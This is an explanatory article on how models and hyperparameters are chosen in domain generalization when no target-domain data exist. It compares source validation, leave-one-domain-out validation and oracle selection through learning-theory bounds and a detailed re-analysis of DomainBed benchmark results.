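# Choosing models and hyperparameters for a domain without data from it

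## The selection problem and the three standard rules

Domain generalization is the branch of machine learning concerned with training a model on data from several conditions so that it predicts well under a condition absent from the training data. A domain is a set of data collected under one condition, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. Source domains supply the labelled examples for training. The target domain is where the model will have to work, and nobody has data from it beforehand, labelled or unlabelled. (The neighbouring field of domain adaptation is easier in one respect, since it allows unlabelled target examples during training.)

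The simplest way to train in this setting is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the examples from all the source domains and minimises the average loss over the pool. For n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a model f, this average is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is.

That formula does not specify the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's parameters), the strength of regularisation (a pull towards simpler models), the number of updates or the network architecture. Training does not set these hyperparameters either, so practitioners try several values, compare the resulting models on some validation data and keep the best one. This is called model selection, and nearly every published or deployed network has gone through it, sometimes with only a few learning rates tried. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz,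 2021) searched more widely, drawing 20 random settings for each training method and each target domain. For its larger networks, the learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to about 0.0003, and the weight decay, a common regulariser, from 0.000001 to 0.01. Many later studies follow the protocol of its software testbed, DomainBed.

### Why validation normally works

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give the standard example in *Understanding Machine Learning*, where they fit polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 10 to a small set of points. Degree 10 has the lowest error on those points because it can bend to pass near each of them, but degree 3 is the best choice because it does better on new points.

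A theorem in the same book explains why fresh points give a reliable estimate of error. If r candidate models are evaluated on m validation examples not used in training, with a loss between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate's validation error lies within √(ln(2r/δ) / (2m)) of its true error. For 2,000 validation examples and δ = 5%, that margin is 3.0 percentage points with one candidate, 4.1 with 20 and 5.1 with 1,000. Because the number of candidates enters only through a logarithm, adding candidates reduces accuracy only slightly, unless there are very many for the size of the validation set.

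The theorem requires the validation examples to come from the same distribution as the data on which the model will later work. When the target is a different domain, a validation set from the sources measures source error well, but selection depends on target error. A model's target error equals its validation error, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the validation set grows, plus the difference between its target error and its source error. Adding source images to the validation set does not reduce this last difference. If the difference were the same for all candidates, their ranking would carry over to the target, but source validation scores alone cannot confirm that it is. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call source error a highly biased estimator of target error when the gap between the domains is large.

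Trial and error on source data does not solve the selection problem either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that the validation scores used to choose the architecture and regulariser come from the training distribution, so they leave behaviour outside it undetermined. This also matters for AI safety, because models that look equal in every available test can behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics in which models with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain behaved very differently in deployment domains.

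### The methods and the benchmarks

Specialised methods extend ERM in the hope that what holds across the source domains will also hold in the target. One family matches features, the internal representations that a network computes from its inputs. CORAL aligns the mean and covariance of the features across source domains, MMD reduces the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between the domains' feature distributions, and DANN trains the network against an adversary trained to tell the domains apart. IRM and VREx use invariance penalties. IRM favours features on which the same linear classifier is optimal in every source domain, and VREx approximates this by penalising the variance of the error across domains. Group DRO gives more weight to the domains with larger errors. Mixup trains on blends of two examples from different domains, with their labels blended to match.

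Most of these methods add their own hyperparameters, often with very wide ranges. In DomainBed, the IRM penalty weight ranges from 0.1 to 100,000, and the corresponding weight for DANN ranges from 0.01 to 100. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty weight of zero. The selection rule therefore partly determines how strongly the specialised method affects the chosen model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

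Seven image datasets recur in the comparisons:

- Colored MNIST has 70,000 red or blue handwritten digits in two classes; colour predicts the label better than shape does in two of its three domains, and points the wrong way in the third.
- Rotated MNIST has 70,000 digits in ten classes, and its six domains are rotations from 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15.
- PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, drawn from art, cartoons, photos and sketches.
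- VLCS has 10,729 photographs in five classes, and its domains are four photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007).
- Office-Home has 15,588 images in 65 classes, in the four domains art, clipart, product and real.
- TerraIncognita has 24,788 camera-trap photographs of wild animals in ten classes, from four locations.
- DomainNet is by far the largest, with 586,575 images in 345 classes and six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real images and sketches.

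The two MNIST variants are synthetic, so their makers know exactly what changes between domains. In the other five datasets, the domains differ in ways nobody fully controls. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz admit that realism is a weak point, because the easiest approach for anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them. They suggest different hospitals, or self-driving cars in different cities, as more realistic tests.

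### Three rules on one case

For example, a researcher might use PACS with photo, art and cartoon as the source domains and sketch as the target, and train with one method under 20 hyperparameter settings. Following the DomainBed layout, the researcher shuffles each domain and splits it into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). The large part of sketch is reserved for the final reported accuracy, and no selection rule may use it.

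Source validation, also called training-domain validation, trains one model per setting on the large parts of photo, art and cartoon together. It then measures all 20 models on the small parts of those three domains and keeps the best. This takes 20 training runs and uses no sketches. It assumes that sketches follow a distribution similar to that of the sources, which is a strong assumption here because sketches lack most of the colour and texture of photos and paintings. Some studies average the accuracies of the domains instead of pooling all the validation images, because pooling gives a large domain more weight than a small one. According to *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, most studies in that field select by source validation.

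Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real problem inside the sources. For each setting it trains three models:

1. one on art and cartoon, tested on photo;
2. one on photo and cartoon, tested on art;
3. one on photo and art, tested on cartoon.

The score of a setting is the average of the three accuracies. The setting with the highest score then gets one more training run, on all three sources, and the resulting model is used on the sketches. The comparison takes 60 runs and the final model takes one, for a total of 61, again without any sketches. The two rules can easily disagree. Suppose setting A reaches 96% on the pooled validation images and averages 70% on withheld domains, while B reaches 95% and 73%. Then source validation chooses A and leave-one-domain-out validation chooses B.

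Leaving domains out assumes that the sources and the target are all drawn from one population of domains, so that success on a held-out source predicts success on the target. Three sources are a small sample of such a population. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, adds that the shifts between the sources may not represent the shift to a new target. A setting that transfers well from photos and art to cartoons may still do badly on line drawings.

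The practical objection to this rule is that it takes more compute. With three sources, each setting needs three runs, where source validation needs one. The number of runs grows with the number of sources, so on DomainNet, with five sources, the same 20 settings take 101 runs. Each run also has less training data. *OoD-Bench* (2021) drops the rule partly for this reason, since withholding one of only two sources, as in Colored MNIST, removes a large share of the training examples. Withholding one of two also leaves each model with a single domain, so the rule would tune a method like CORAL, which works on differences between domains, using runs in which the method has no effect.

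Oracle selection takes the same 20 models as source validation, evaluates each once on the labelled small part of sketch, and keeps the best. It needs no assumption about how the domains relate, but it does need labelled target data, which someone deploying a model to a truly new domain would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow one target evaluation per hyperparameter setting, at the last step of training, because anyone with unlimited access to labelled target data could simply train on it. They also tried limiting the number of target images instead, but found the results too noisy. Even with the limit on evaluations, they do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark. You et al. object on practical grounds that anyone who has some labelled target data would often get better results by training on it.

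Oracle selection should be used as a reference point. The oracle gap is the target accuracy it gains over a source-only rule with the same candidates, and it estimates how much a better rule could recover. For ERM in DomainBed, the gap averages roughly two percentage points. This estimate can be too high, because oracle selection uses the target distribution, or too low, because the limit on target evaluations excludes candidates that a less restricted search would have considered, so it is not a strict upper bound.

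Some studies reserve a further domain, neither source nor target, for validation. The organisers of VisDA, a 2018 adaptation challenge that moved from synthetic to real images, released a labelled validation set of this kind because they could not publish the test labels and did not trust the source labels for selection. This is sensible when a spare domain exists, but the choice of that domain can bring in knowledge of the target. In some experiments, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted a misleading correlation in the data and set its strength in the validation domain between its strengths in the training and test domains. A hospital could do this only if it already knew which way the target would differ.

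The term "leave-one-domain-out" can confuse readers because it also refers to the way benchmarks rotate the target domain, with sketch held out for testing in one round, photo in the next, and so on. A paper that rotates its targets this way can use any of the three selection rules. *DSP-Reg* (2026), for example, uses the term for this rotation but selects hyperparameters on validation data from the training domains.

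### What target data can select

Target labels can enter at three levels: the checkpoint, the hyperparameters and the method itself.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one step of a training run. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) trains each run for 10,000 steps and evaluates every 100, which gives about 100 checkpoints to choose from. It picks the checkpoint by mean accuracy on source validation data, then picks the hyperparameters separately by mean validation accuracy over three random seeds. Neither choice uses target labels. Choosing checkpoints by target labels would give about 2,000 candidates for 20 hyperparameter settings instead of 20, so the ban on early stopping in DomainBed's oracle rule is a substantial restriction. *WOODS* (2022), a set of time-series benchmarks, includes a mixed rule called "oracle train-domain validation",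 which sets aside validation data from the sources but still queries the target once per training run.

The most familiar leak is tuning hyperparameters with target labels, but it is not always visible. You et al. describe papers that report one fixed setting for all the tasks in a dataset without explaining how it was chosen. They suspect that researchers tuned it with target labels on one task and reused it for the others. Subpopulation labels raise a similar problem. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) counts selection by worst-group accuracy as oracle selection for any method that claims not to need such labels.

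The choice of method is the hardest to check. A researcher who invents ten penalties, tunes each by source validation and publishes the one with the best sketch accuracy has selected with sketch labels, even though no individual run used them. The same holds for someone who invents a selection rule. Zaveri uses different datasets for developing the rule and for choosing configurations with it. He designed his rule while looking at target results on VLCS and Office-Home, then froze it before training or testing anything on TerraIncognita or the ten domains he used from SVIRO.

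## What theory says source data can reveal about the target

Source validation and leave-one-domain-out validation each depend on an assumption about how the target relates to the sources. Learning theory makes both assumptions precise. It also gives some results that require no assumptions about the target, and these are mostly negative.

### The distance between domains

The standard result behind source validation comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. For every model h in a class H, such as all networks with one architecture,

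target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ.

D is a distance between the two domains. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and D is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of models. (The original paper writes D as half the HΔH-divergence.) The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint predictor, the model in H for which that sum is smallest.

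The proof compares h with the best joint predictor, h*. Wherever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most D higher than their disagreement rate on the sources. On the sources, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

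D and λ are the same for every candidate in H, so the candidate with the lowest source error also has the lowest bound. This is the theoretical case for source validation, and its strength depends on the size of D + λ. By the same argument with the domains exchanged, source error exceeds target error by at most D + λ, so a candidate's two errors differ by at most D + λ. The candidate with the lowest source error therefore has a target error at most 2(D + λ) above the lowest in H. Leaving aside sampling error, source validation can lose at most two percentage points if D + λ is one point, but up to 30 if D + λ is 15. A limit of 30 points is little help in choosing between candidates that differ by a point or two.

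The bound also does not determine which of two models has the lower target error unless their source errors differ by more than 2(D + λ). Suppose D + λ is 15 points, so the gap must exceed 30 points, and candidates A and B have source errors of 4% and 6%. Their target errors can be at most 19% and 21%, so they could be 18% for A and 8% for B. Source validation would still choose A.

Nobody can check beforehand which case applies. Estimating D takes target inputs and estimating λ takes target labels, and domain generalization has neither.

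### Three sources are a sample of three

Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that the sources and the target come from one population of domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat this population as a probability distribution over domains and aim for the highest expected accuracy over it. Under this assumption, each withheld source is a fair test of how a setting performs on a new domain.

The number of trials is the number of domains, however many images each domain has. Two thousand withheld photos measure a model's accuracy on photos quite precisely, but photos are only one domain. The validation theorem in the previous section gives a rough idea of how many domains are needed if we count domains instead of examples. For 20 candidates, three domains and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is 106 percentage points, so the theorem rules out nothing. A margin of 5 points would take about 1,340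 domains. These figures allow for the worst possible spread between domains, and real domains vary less. However, the theorem also assumes independent trials, while leave-one-domain-out validation uses each source both to test one model and to train the others.

The PACS results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give a more realistic spread. Under source validation, ERM reaches 84.7% when art is the target, 80.8% on cartoons, 97.2% on photos and 79.3% on sketches. The standard deviation of these four accuracies is 8.1 points, so an average over three such domains has a standard error of 4.7 points. Selection depends on the difference between two candidates on the same domains, which varies less but is often small too. CORAL beats ERM by 3.6 points on art and 0.3 on photos, and loses by 0.8 on cartoons and 0.5 on sketches. Its average lead is about 0.7 points with a standard error of 1.0, and it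 would trail ERM on average if art were excluded.

More data from the same few domains cannot make up for this. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound for a learner that has unlimited examples from each of E training domains and so knows each of them completely. The labels are binary, all domains share the same m possible inputs, and a number h between 0 and 1 sets how far the domains' labels must be from a coin toss. For any learning algorithm, some distribution over domains makes its expected error exceed that of the best possible classifier by at least

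c · min( (m − 1)/(E·h), √((m − 1)/E) ),

where c is a positive constant. When h is close to zero, an excess error of ε therefore requires a number of domains proportional to (m − 1)/ε², and halving the excess error takes four times as many. For larger h the requirement grows as 1/ε, so halving it takes twice as many. The reason is much the same as in estimating the bias of a coin: a domain that labels a point one way is a single toss, no matter how many examples come from it.

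The theorem requires E to be at least the VC dimension of the model class, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For a modern network, that number is far larger than the handful of source domains in each DomainBed dataset, so the theorem does not strictly cover those datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the true bound may be even higher with fewer domains, but they do not prove it. They also leave c unspecified, so the result gives a rate of improvement but not a sufficient number of domains. Still, the usual counts give little reason for optimism. The DomainBed datasets have three to six domains, including the target. In WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts, the counts run from 5 in a tumour dataset to 323 in a camera-trap dataset and 120,084 in a molecular one.

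Wang and colleagues also trained nine methods on versions of Colored MNIST with more domains. They chose at random how often colour agreed with the label in each source domain, and colour carried no information about the label in the target. With source validation, ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with 4 source domains to 73.1% with 20 and 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% that shape alone allows. Oracle selection never added more than 0.3 points for ERM. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy because the target lies in the middle of the range that the sources cover. They also kept every method at its default hyperparameters, so the selection rules had little to choose between.

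### Results that assume nothing about the target

If we drop both assumptions and let the target be any distribution, no rule that uses only source data is guaranteed to select a candidate with the best target accuracy for every target. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* for any fixed source data and any finite list of candidates in which at least two label some input differently.

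Suppose candidate A labels an image "dog" and candidate B labels it "horse". One possible target consists of this image alone, with the correct label "dog", and another consists of the same image with the correct label "horse". Candidates that answer "dog" are perfect on the first target and wrong on the second, so no candidate is best on both. The selection rule must behave the same way in both cases because the source data are the same. If it picks a best candidate for the "dog" target with probability p, it picks one for the "horse" target with probability at most 1 − p. It therefore succeeds no more than half the time on at least one of the two targets.

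Liu and colleagues state the result for checkpoints from one training run, but the proof works for any finite list of models, such as those from 20 hyperparameter settings. It applies to source validation, leave-one-domain-out validation and any other source-only rule. The result is weak in practice because the proof relies on a target made of one image with an arbitrary label, which is nothing like a new hospital. It rules out only a universal guarantee, and Liu and colleagues note that source data may still be useful when the shift has some structure.

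In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) study what a learner can achieve when the target is unrestricted. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool that well-funded research hospitals train on their own patients and that clinics elsewhere, with hardly any data, then use. They assume that some model in the class has an error of at most α on every source. They then set a somewhat higher tolerance β and discard every model whose error exceeds β on any source. Source data give no reason to prefer one surviving model to another on an unseen target, so the goal is only to do at most ε worse than the worst survivor. This guarantee is useful only when the sources are informative enough that all the survivors do well. Unlike ordinary source validation with pooled accuracy, where a good score at one hospital can offset a failure at another, this method requires a candidate to pass on each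 source separately.

Even this modest goal is expensive. With k sources, a class of VC dimension d and a permitted failure probability δ, the number of labelled source examples needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

β/(β − α)² · k · (d + ln(1/δ)).

If a survivor may exceed the tolerance on a small fraction γ of the sources, 1/γ replaces k, and beyond that point adding sources no longer raises the total. (This assumes that γ is at least 1/k, so it makes no difference with three or four sources.)

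Dwork and colleagues show that, in the worst case, labelled target examples do not reduce the number of source examples needed by more than a constant factor until there are on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² of them. With that many, a learner could train on the target examples alone. For d = 100 and 5% for both ε and δ, the expression comes to about 41,000, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

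That result is about learning a model from a large class. Choosing among 20 finished models is a smaller problem, and the validation theorem implies that about 1,340 labelled target examples would be enough to measure all 20 to within 5 points. So a small target sample can still be useful for selection despite the lower bound.

In the proof's hard case, every wrong model exceeds the tolerance on exactly one source, by a small margin, and does as well as the right model on all the others. On the target, every wrong model performs at chance. A learner has to find the one right model among them. Real hospitals need not follow this pattern. Worst-case results show that every learner, or every selection rule, fails on some set of domains, but not how common such sets are.

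Liu and colleagues also give a condition under which source rankings carry over to the target. They express each candidate's target accuracy as an increasing function of its source accuracy, plus a residual specific to that candidate, and define ω as the largest difference between any two residuals. A candidate that beats another on the sources also beats it on the target if the function turns its source lead into a lead of more than ω. A 30-point loss on the target therefore doesn't change the ranking if all candidates suffer it equally, but a 2-point spread in the residuals can change it if the candidates are only 1 point apart. This is less demanding than requiring a small D + λ, because the domains may be far apart as long as the candidates lose similar amounts. However, calculating the residuals requires target labels, so the condition can't help during selection. Researchers can only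 measure on benchmarks, after the fact, how often something like it holds.

### Colored MNIST worked through

Colored MNIST is simple enough for an exact calculation. In the construction Wang and colleagues describe, digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped, so shape agrees with the final label in 75% of cases. Colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% or 10% of cases, depending on the domain.

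A model that uses only shape scores 75% in all three domains. One that uses only colour scores 90%, 80% and 10%, and one that reverses the colour rule scores 10%, 20% and 90%. Guessing scores 50%. Within any one domain, combining colour and shape does not beat colour alone, because colour (reversed in the 10% domain) is more reliable than shape, so the best model follows colour whenever the two conflict.

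Source validation averages over the two source domains:

- With the 10% domain as the target, colour averages 85% on the sources and shape 75%. The rule selects colour, which scores 10% on the target.
- With the 80% domain as the target, colour averages 50% on the sources and shape 75%. The rule selects shape, which scores 75%.
- With the 90% domain as the target, colour averages 45%, reversed colour 55% and shape 75%. The rule again selects shape, for 75%.

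With only two sources, each trial in leave-one-domain-out validation trains on a single domain. A well-trained model learns colour rather than shape, because colour is the better clue within each domain. When the 90% domain is the target, the model trained on the 80% domain learns colour and scores 10% on the withheld 10% domain. The model trained on the 10% domain learns reversed colour and scores 20% on the withheld 80% domain. Their average is 15%, while a setting too weak to learn anything scores 50% by guessing. A model that applies what it has learned to a fraction q of the images and guesses on the rest scores 50 − 35q percent on average. Settings that learn less therefore score higher, and the rule selects the weakest one. If that setting is still too weak to learn anything in the final training run on both sources, the model scores 50% on the target.

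The same thing happens with the 80% domain as the target, where both scores on withheld domains are 10%. With the 10% domain as the target, colour predicts the label in the same direction in both source domains. A colour model therefore averages 85% on the withheld domains and is selected, but it scores 10% on the target.

The ERM results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz for each domain are close to these predictions:

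| Target domain (colour agrees with label) | Source validation, predicted | Source validation, measured | Leave-one-domain-out, predicted | Leave-one-domain-out, measured | Oracle selection, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 71.7% | 50% | 50.0% | 71.8% |
| 80% | 75% | 72.9% | 50% | 50.1% | 72.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 10% | 10.0% | 28.7% |

The results do not list the settings that each rule selected, so the weak setting is an inference, though probably a safe one. The standard error over the three repetitions is only 0.2 points for both of these targets, so the 50% average is unlikely to be a mix of repetitions near 90% and others near 10%. Ten of the 14 methods score within a point of 50% on the 90% domain under leave-one-domain-out validation. The other four have standard errors between 2.4 and 10.9 points, which suggests that the rule selected different kinds of model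 in different repetitions.

One method, ARM, does not fit the calculation for source validation. It reaches 82.0% on the 90% domain, more than shape alone allows. The calculation covers only models with one fixed rule, but ARM's classifier also receives a learned summary of the domain, so it can treat colour differently in different domains.

Oracle selection helps on the 10% domain, but no method gets near the 75% accuracy that relying on shape would give. IRM does best with 58.5% (standard error 3.3 points), followed by VREx with 55.2%. Wang and colleagues write that no method beats random guessing on this domain under any of the three rules, but the IRM result contradicts this. A selection rule can only choose among the models that training has produced, and none of these searches seems to have produced one that relies on shape when both sources favour colour.

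In the same case, the divergence bound is of little use for ranking the models. The colour and shape models disagree on 32.5% of the images in the 90% and 80% domains and on 70% of those in the 10% domain, so D is at least 37.5 points. The best joint predictor is the shape model, with an error of 25% on both source and target, so λ is 50 points. With D at 37.5, the bound on target error is 102.5% for the colour model and 112.5% for the shape model. Both bounds are above 100%, so they rule out no error rate, and the colour model has the lower bound even though it gets 90% of the target wrong.

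The source data also don't show that a careful researcher should have chosen shape. If colour had agreed with the label in 95% of target cases, it would have been the better choice by 20 points. Colour is better whenever that agreement is above 75%, and shape is better below it. The two source domains, where colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of cases, would look the same either way.

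## Standard training and specialised methods under the same three rules

Colored MNIST is a constructed case. To find out how much the selection rule matters more widely, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models in DomainBed, covering ERM and 13 specialised methods on all seven datasets. They used each domain in turn as the target, for a total of 31 targets. For each method and target, they applied all three selection rules to 20 random hyperparameter settings, with the data splits and the limit on oracle evaluations described for PACS.

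They ran a new search for every method and target, even for hyperparameters that all methods share, such as the learning rate. They also repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and data splits. Repeating only the final training run doesn't show how much the results depend on luck in the search, where one method can beat another simply because one of its 20 draws happened to be good. An earlier version of the study, from July 2020, had nine methods and 45,900 networks.

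For the five real datasets, they used ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and fine-tuned every layer except batch normalisation. They froze those layers because they rescale features using the statistics of each training batch, which differ between domains. They also applied random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images. For the two MNIST datasets, they used a small convolutional network and no image augmentation. In Rotated MNIST, they gave each rotation its own digits, because the usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits for every domain, which leaks test digits into training.

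### The averages and where they come from

The table gives average target accuracy in percent for ERM and four of the specialised methods. The last three columns are simple averages calculated from the published results, leaving out Colored MNIST.

| Method | Source validation, all 7 | Leave-one-domain-out, all 7 | Oracle, all 7 | Source validation, other 6 | Leave-one-domain-out, other 6 | Oracle, other 6 |
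|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 69.2 | 71.0 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| VREx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 68.4 |

ERM drops 3.4 points when leave-one-domain-out validation replaces source validation. Most of that drop comes from Colored MNIST, where withholding one of the two sources makes the rule favour models that have learned nothing. Without that dataset, the drop is about 1.5 points.

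The oracle gap for ERM is 2.1 points by the table, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give it as 2.3 in their text. It is very uneven across the datasets:

| Dataset | ERM, source validation | ERM, oracle | Oracle gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 57.8 | +6.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | −0.2 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.6 | +0.1 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 86.7 | +1.2 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 66.4 | −0.1 |
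| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 53.0 | +6.9 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 41.3 | +0.4 |

Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita together account for about 90% of the gap. The gap averages only 0.3 points on the other five datasets, so a perfect rule for choosing among these candidates would have gained almost nothing there, at least under the limits placed on this oracle. Those limits can even make the oracle do worse than source validation. On SUN09, one of the four VLCS collections, the ERM model chosen by the oracle scores 70.9%, while the one chosen by source validation scores 73.4%, probably in part because the oracle cannot stop a training run early.

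TerraIncognita is the more interesting of the two exceptions because it wasn't designed to make a selection rule fail. The oracle improves ERM's results at all four camera locations, by 9.6, 7.2, 3.2 and 7.5 points. Results under source validation are also unstable. At the location with the largest gap, the standard error over the three repetitions is 4.4 points under source validation and 0.9 under the oracle. The searches evidently produced good models that source validation selected only some of the time.

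The oracle also changes the ranking on TerraIncognita, in ERM's favour. Eight of the 13 methods score above ERM under source validation, but only Mixup does under the oracle. IRM, for example, leads ERM by 1.5 points with source validation and trails it by 2.5 with the oracle. ERM gained more from target labels than most of the other methods did, perhaps because source validation had worked poorly for ERM.

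Colored MNIST shows the suspected pattern. With the oracle, IRM leads ERM by 9.9 points, VREx by 9.2 and MMD by 5.5. With source validation, these leads shrink to 0.5, 0.3 and zero. IRM's lead comes almost entirely from the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed. On the other two domains, the methods are within half a point of each other. The penalty can help when the link reverses, but a strong penalty lowers accuracy on sources where colour is a good clue, so its benefit is visible only with target labels. ARM is the exception, with a lead of 5.4 points under the oracle and 4.7 under source validation.

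### What unequal tuning does to a comparison

Suppose a paper introduces CORAL, tunes it with the oracle, and compares it with the source-validated ERM result from an earlier paper. CORAL scores 69.2% and ERM 66.6%, so CORAL appears to win by 2.6 points. But tuning ERM with the oracle too raises its score by 2.1 points to 68.7%, which cuts CORAL's lead to 0.5 points. If only ERM used the oracle, it would beat source-validated CORAL (67.5%) by 1.2 points.

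This error can make almost any method look useful, since all 13 specialised methods beat ERM when they are selected with the oracle and ERM is selected with source validation. MMD would lead by 0.3 points, although it trails ERM by 3.3 points when both use source validation. VREx would lead by 1.6 points, although it trails ERM under all three rules when both use the same rule.

With equal tuning, the selection rule makes much less difference to how the methods compare with ERM. The 13 methods gain an average of 2.2 points from the oracle, hardly more than ERM does. They average 0.6 points below ERM under source validation and 0.5 below it under the oracle. CORAL does better against ERM when selection uses no target labels, leading by 0.9 points under source validation. Because the oracle helps ERM too, selecting without target labels erases a method's lead mainly where the original tuning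 was unequal or where the shift reverses a correlation, as in Colored MNIST.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned against comparing oracle results with baselines tuned without an oracle, and asked researchers to label oracle results as such. Recent papers still use different rules, so readers have to check which one each paper uses. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) openly uses the oracle for its main DomainBed results, with 20 settings per method and three repetitions. Even with the oracle, its method shows no significant improvement on the two synthetic datasets. Comparing its scores with source-validated scores from other papers would repeat the error in the CORAL example.

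The names of the rules can also mislead. *DGSAM* (2025) calls its procedure "leave-one-out cross-validation", but it trains on all the source domains together and selects on their validation sets, which is source validation. A reader who took the name literally might compare the result with DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out average for ERM, 63.2%, instead of the correct reference, 66.6%. This mistake would add 3.4 points to the apparent gain.

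### Settings that turn a method into ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that most methods in DomainBed can match ERM because their search ranges include settings that make them behave much like ERM. IRM comes close to ERM when its penalty weight is small. The search draws this weight from between 0.1 and 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, so on average one draw in six is below 1, less than a hundredth of the default of 100. The chance that 20 draws include at least one weight that small is 97%. The search can also weaken the penalty by choosing a long warm-up, up to 10,000 updates, before the full penalty applies.

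If a penalty lowers source accuracy, source validation will tend to pick a run in which the penalty is weak, so the selected model will resemble ERM whichever method is used. The scores on Colored MNIST fit this explanation. Under source validation, 13 of the 14 methods, including ERM, score between 51.4% and 52.1%, while under the oracle all 14 range from 57.0% to 67.7%. DomainBed therefore tests a method together with a selection rule. A result close to ERM means that the pair adds little, which is what matters to someone who has only source data. The penalty might still help at a strength that person has no way of choosing.

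DomainNet contradicts another implication of the argument, that specialised methods should rarely do much worse than ERM because source validation could always select an ERM-like run. Under source validation, ERM reaches 40.9%, while ARM gets 35.5%, IRM 33.9%, VREx 33.6%, Group DRO 33.3% and MMD 23.4%. The validation sets contain tens of thousands of images, so sampling error in validation cannot explain these gaps, and the methods also do badly under oracle selection. The 20 draws apparently contained no run that combined a weak enough penalty with good values for everything else. DomainNet accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 points by which IRM trails ERM on average.

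More draws would make an ERM-like run more likely, but they also give the oracle more to choose from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this for ERM on PACS by raising the number of settings from 20 to 100. They report no significant improvement from the larger search, which is right for source validation, where accuracy went from 85.5% to 85.2%. Under the oracle, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0%, so the oracle gap grew from 1.2 to 2.8 points. On sketches, the target least like its sources, the gap with 100 settings was 4.9 points. These figures are uncertain because they come from three repetitions, but it makes sense that a larger search helps more when selection uses target labels. The size of the search therefore matters when a paper selects models this way, and an average gap of two points is specific to 20 settings.

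### Checking the main claims

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim that no method improves on ERM's average by more than one point under any of the selection rules. This holds for source validation, where CORAL leads by 0.9 points, and for the oracle, where it leads by 0.5. It fails for leave-one-domain-out validation, where CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a lead of 1.8 points. Without Colored MNIST, the lead is still 1.6. The largest part comes from TerraIncognita, where leave-one-domain-out validation works particularly badly for ERM (41.4%, against 46.3% for CORAL). None of the leads in the study passed the researchers' significance test.

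The claim is also about averages over seven datasets, and one of these, Rotated MNIST, cannot separate the methods because nearly all of them score about 98%. On Office-Home, CORAL beats ERM by 2.2 points with source validation, 2.8 with leave-one-domain-out validation and 2.0 with the oracle. With source validation, it leads in all four domains, by 4.0 points on art. CORAL's advantage on this one dataset is consistent and does not depend on tuning with target labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either ERM, as a safe choice, or CORAL.

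Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also claim that well-implemented ERM beats the best previously published results. In the 2020 version, this held on all four datasets they compared. By 2021 it held only on average, 81.9% against 81.6%, because a method called RSC had a published score of 87.8% on PACS, where ERM reached 85.5%. When they ran RSC themselves, it scored 85.2% with source validation and 86.2% with the oracle. Target labels alone therefore do not explain the difference from the published score, and the rest must come from implementation, training details or luck.

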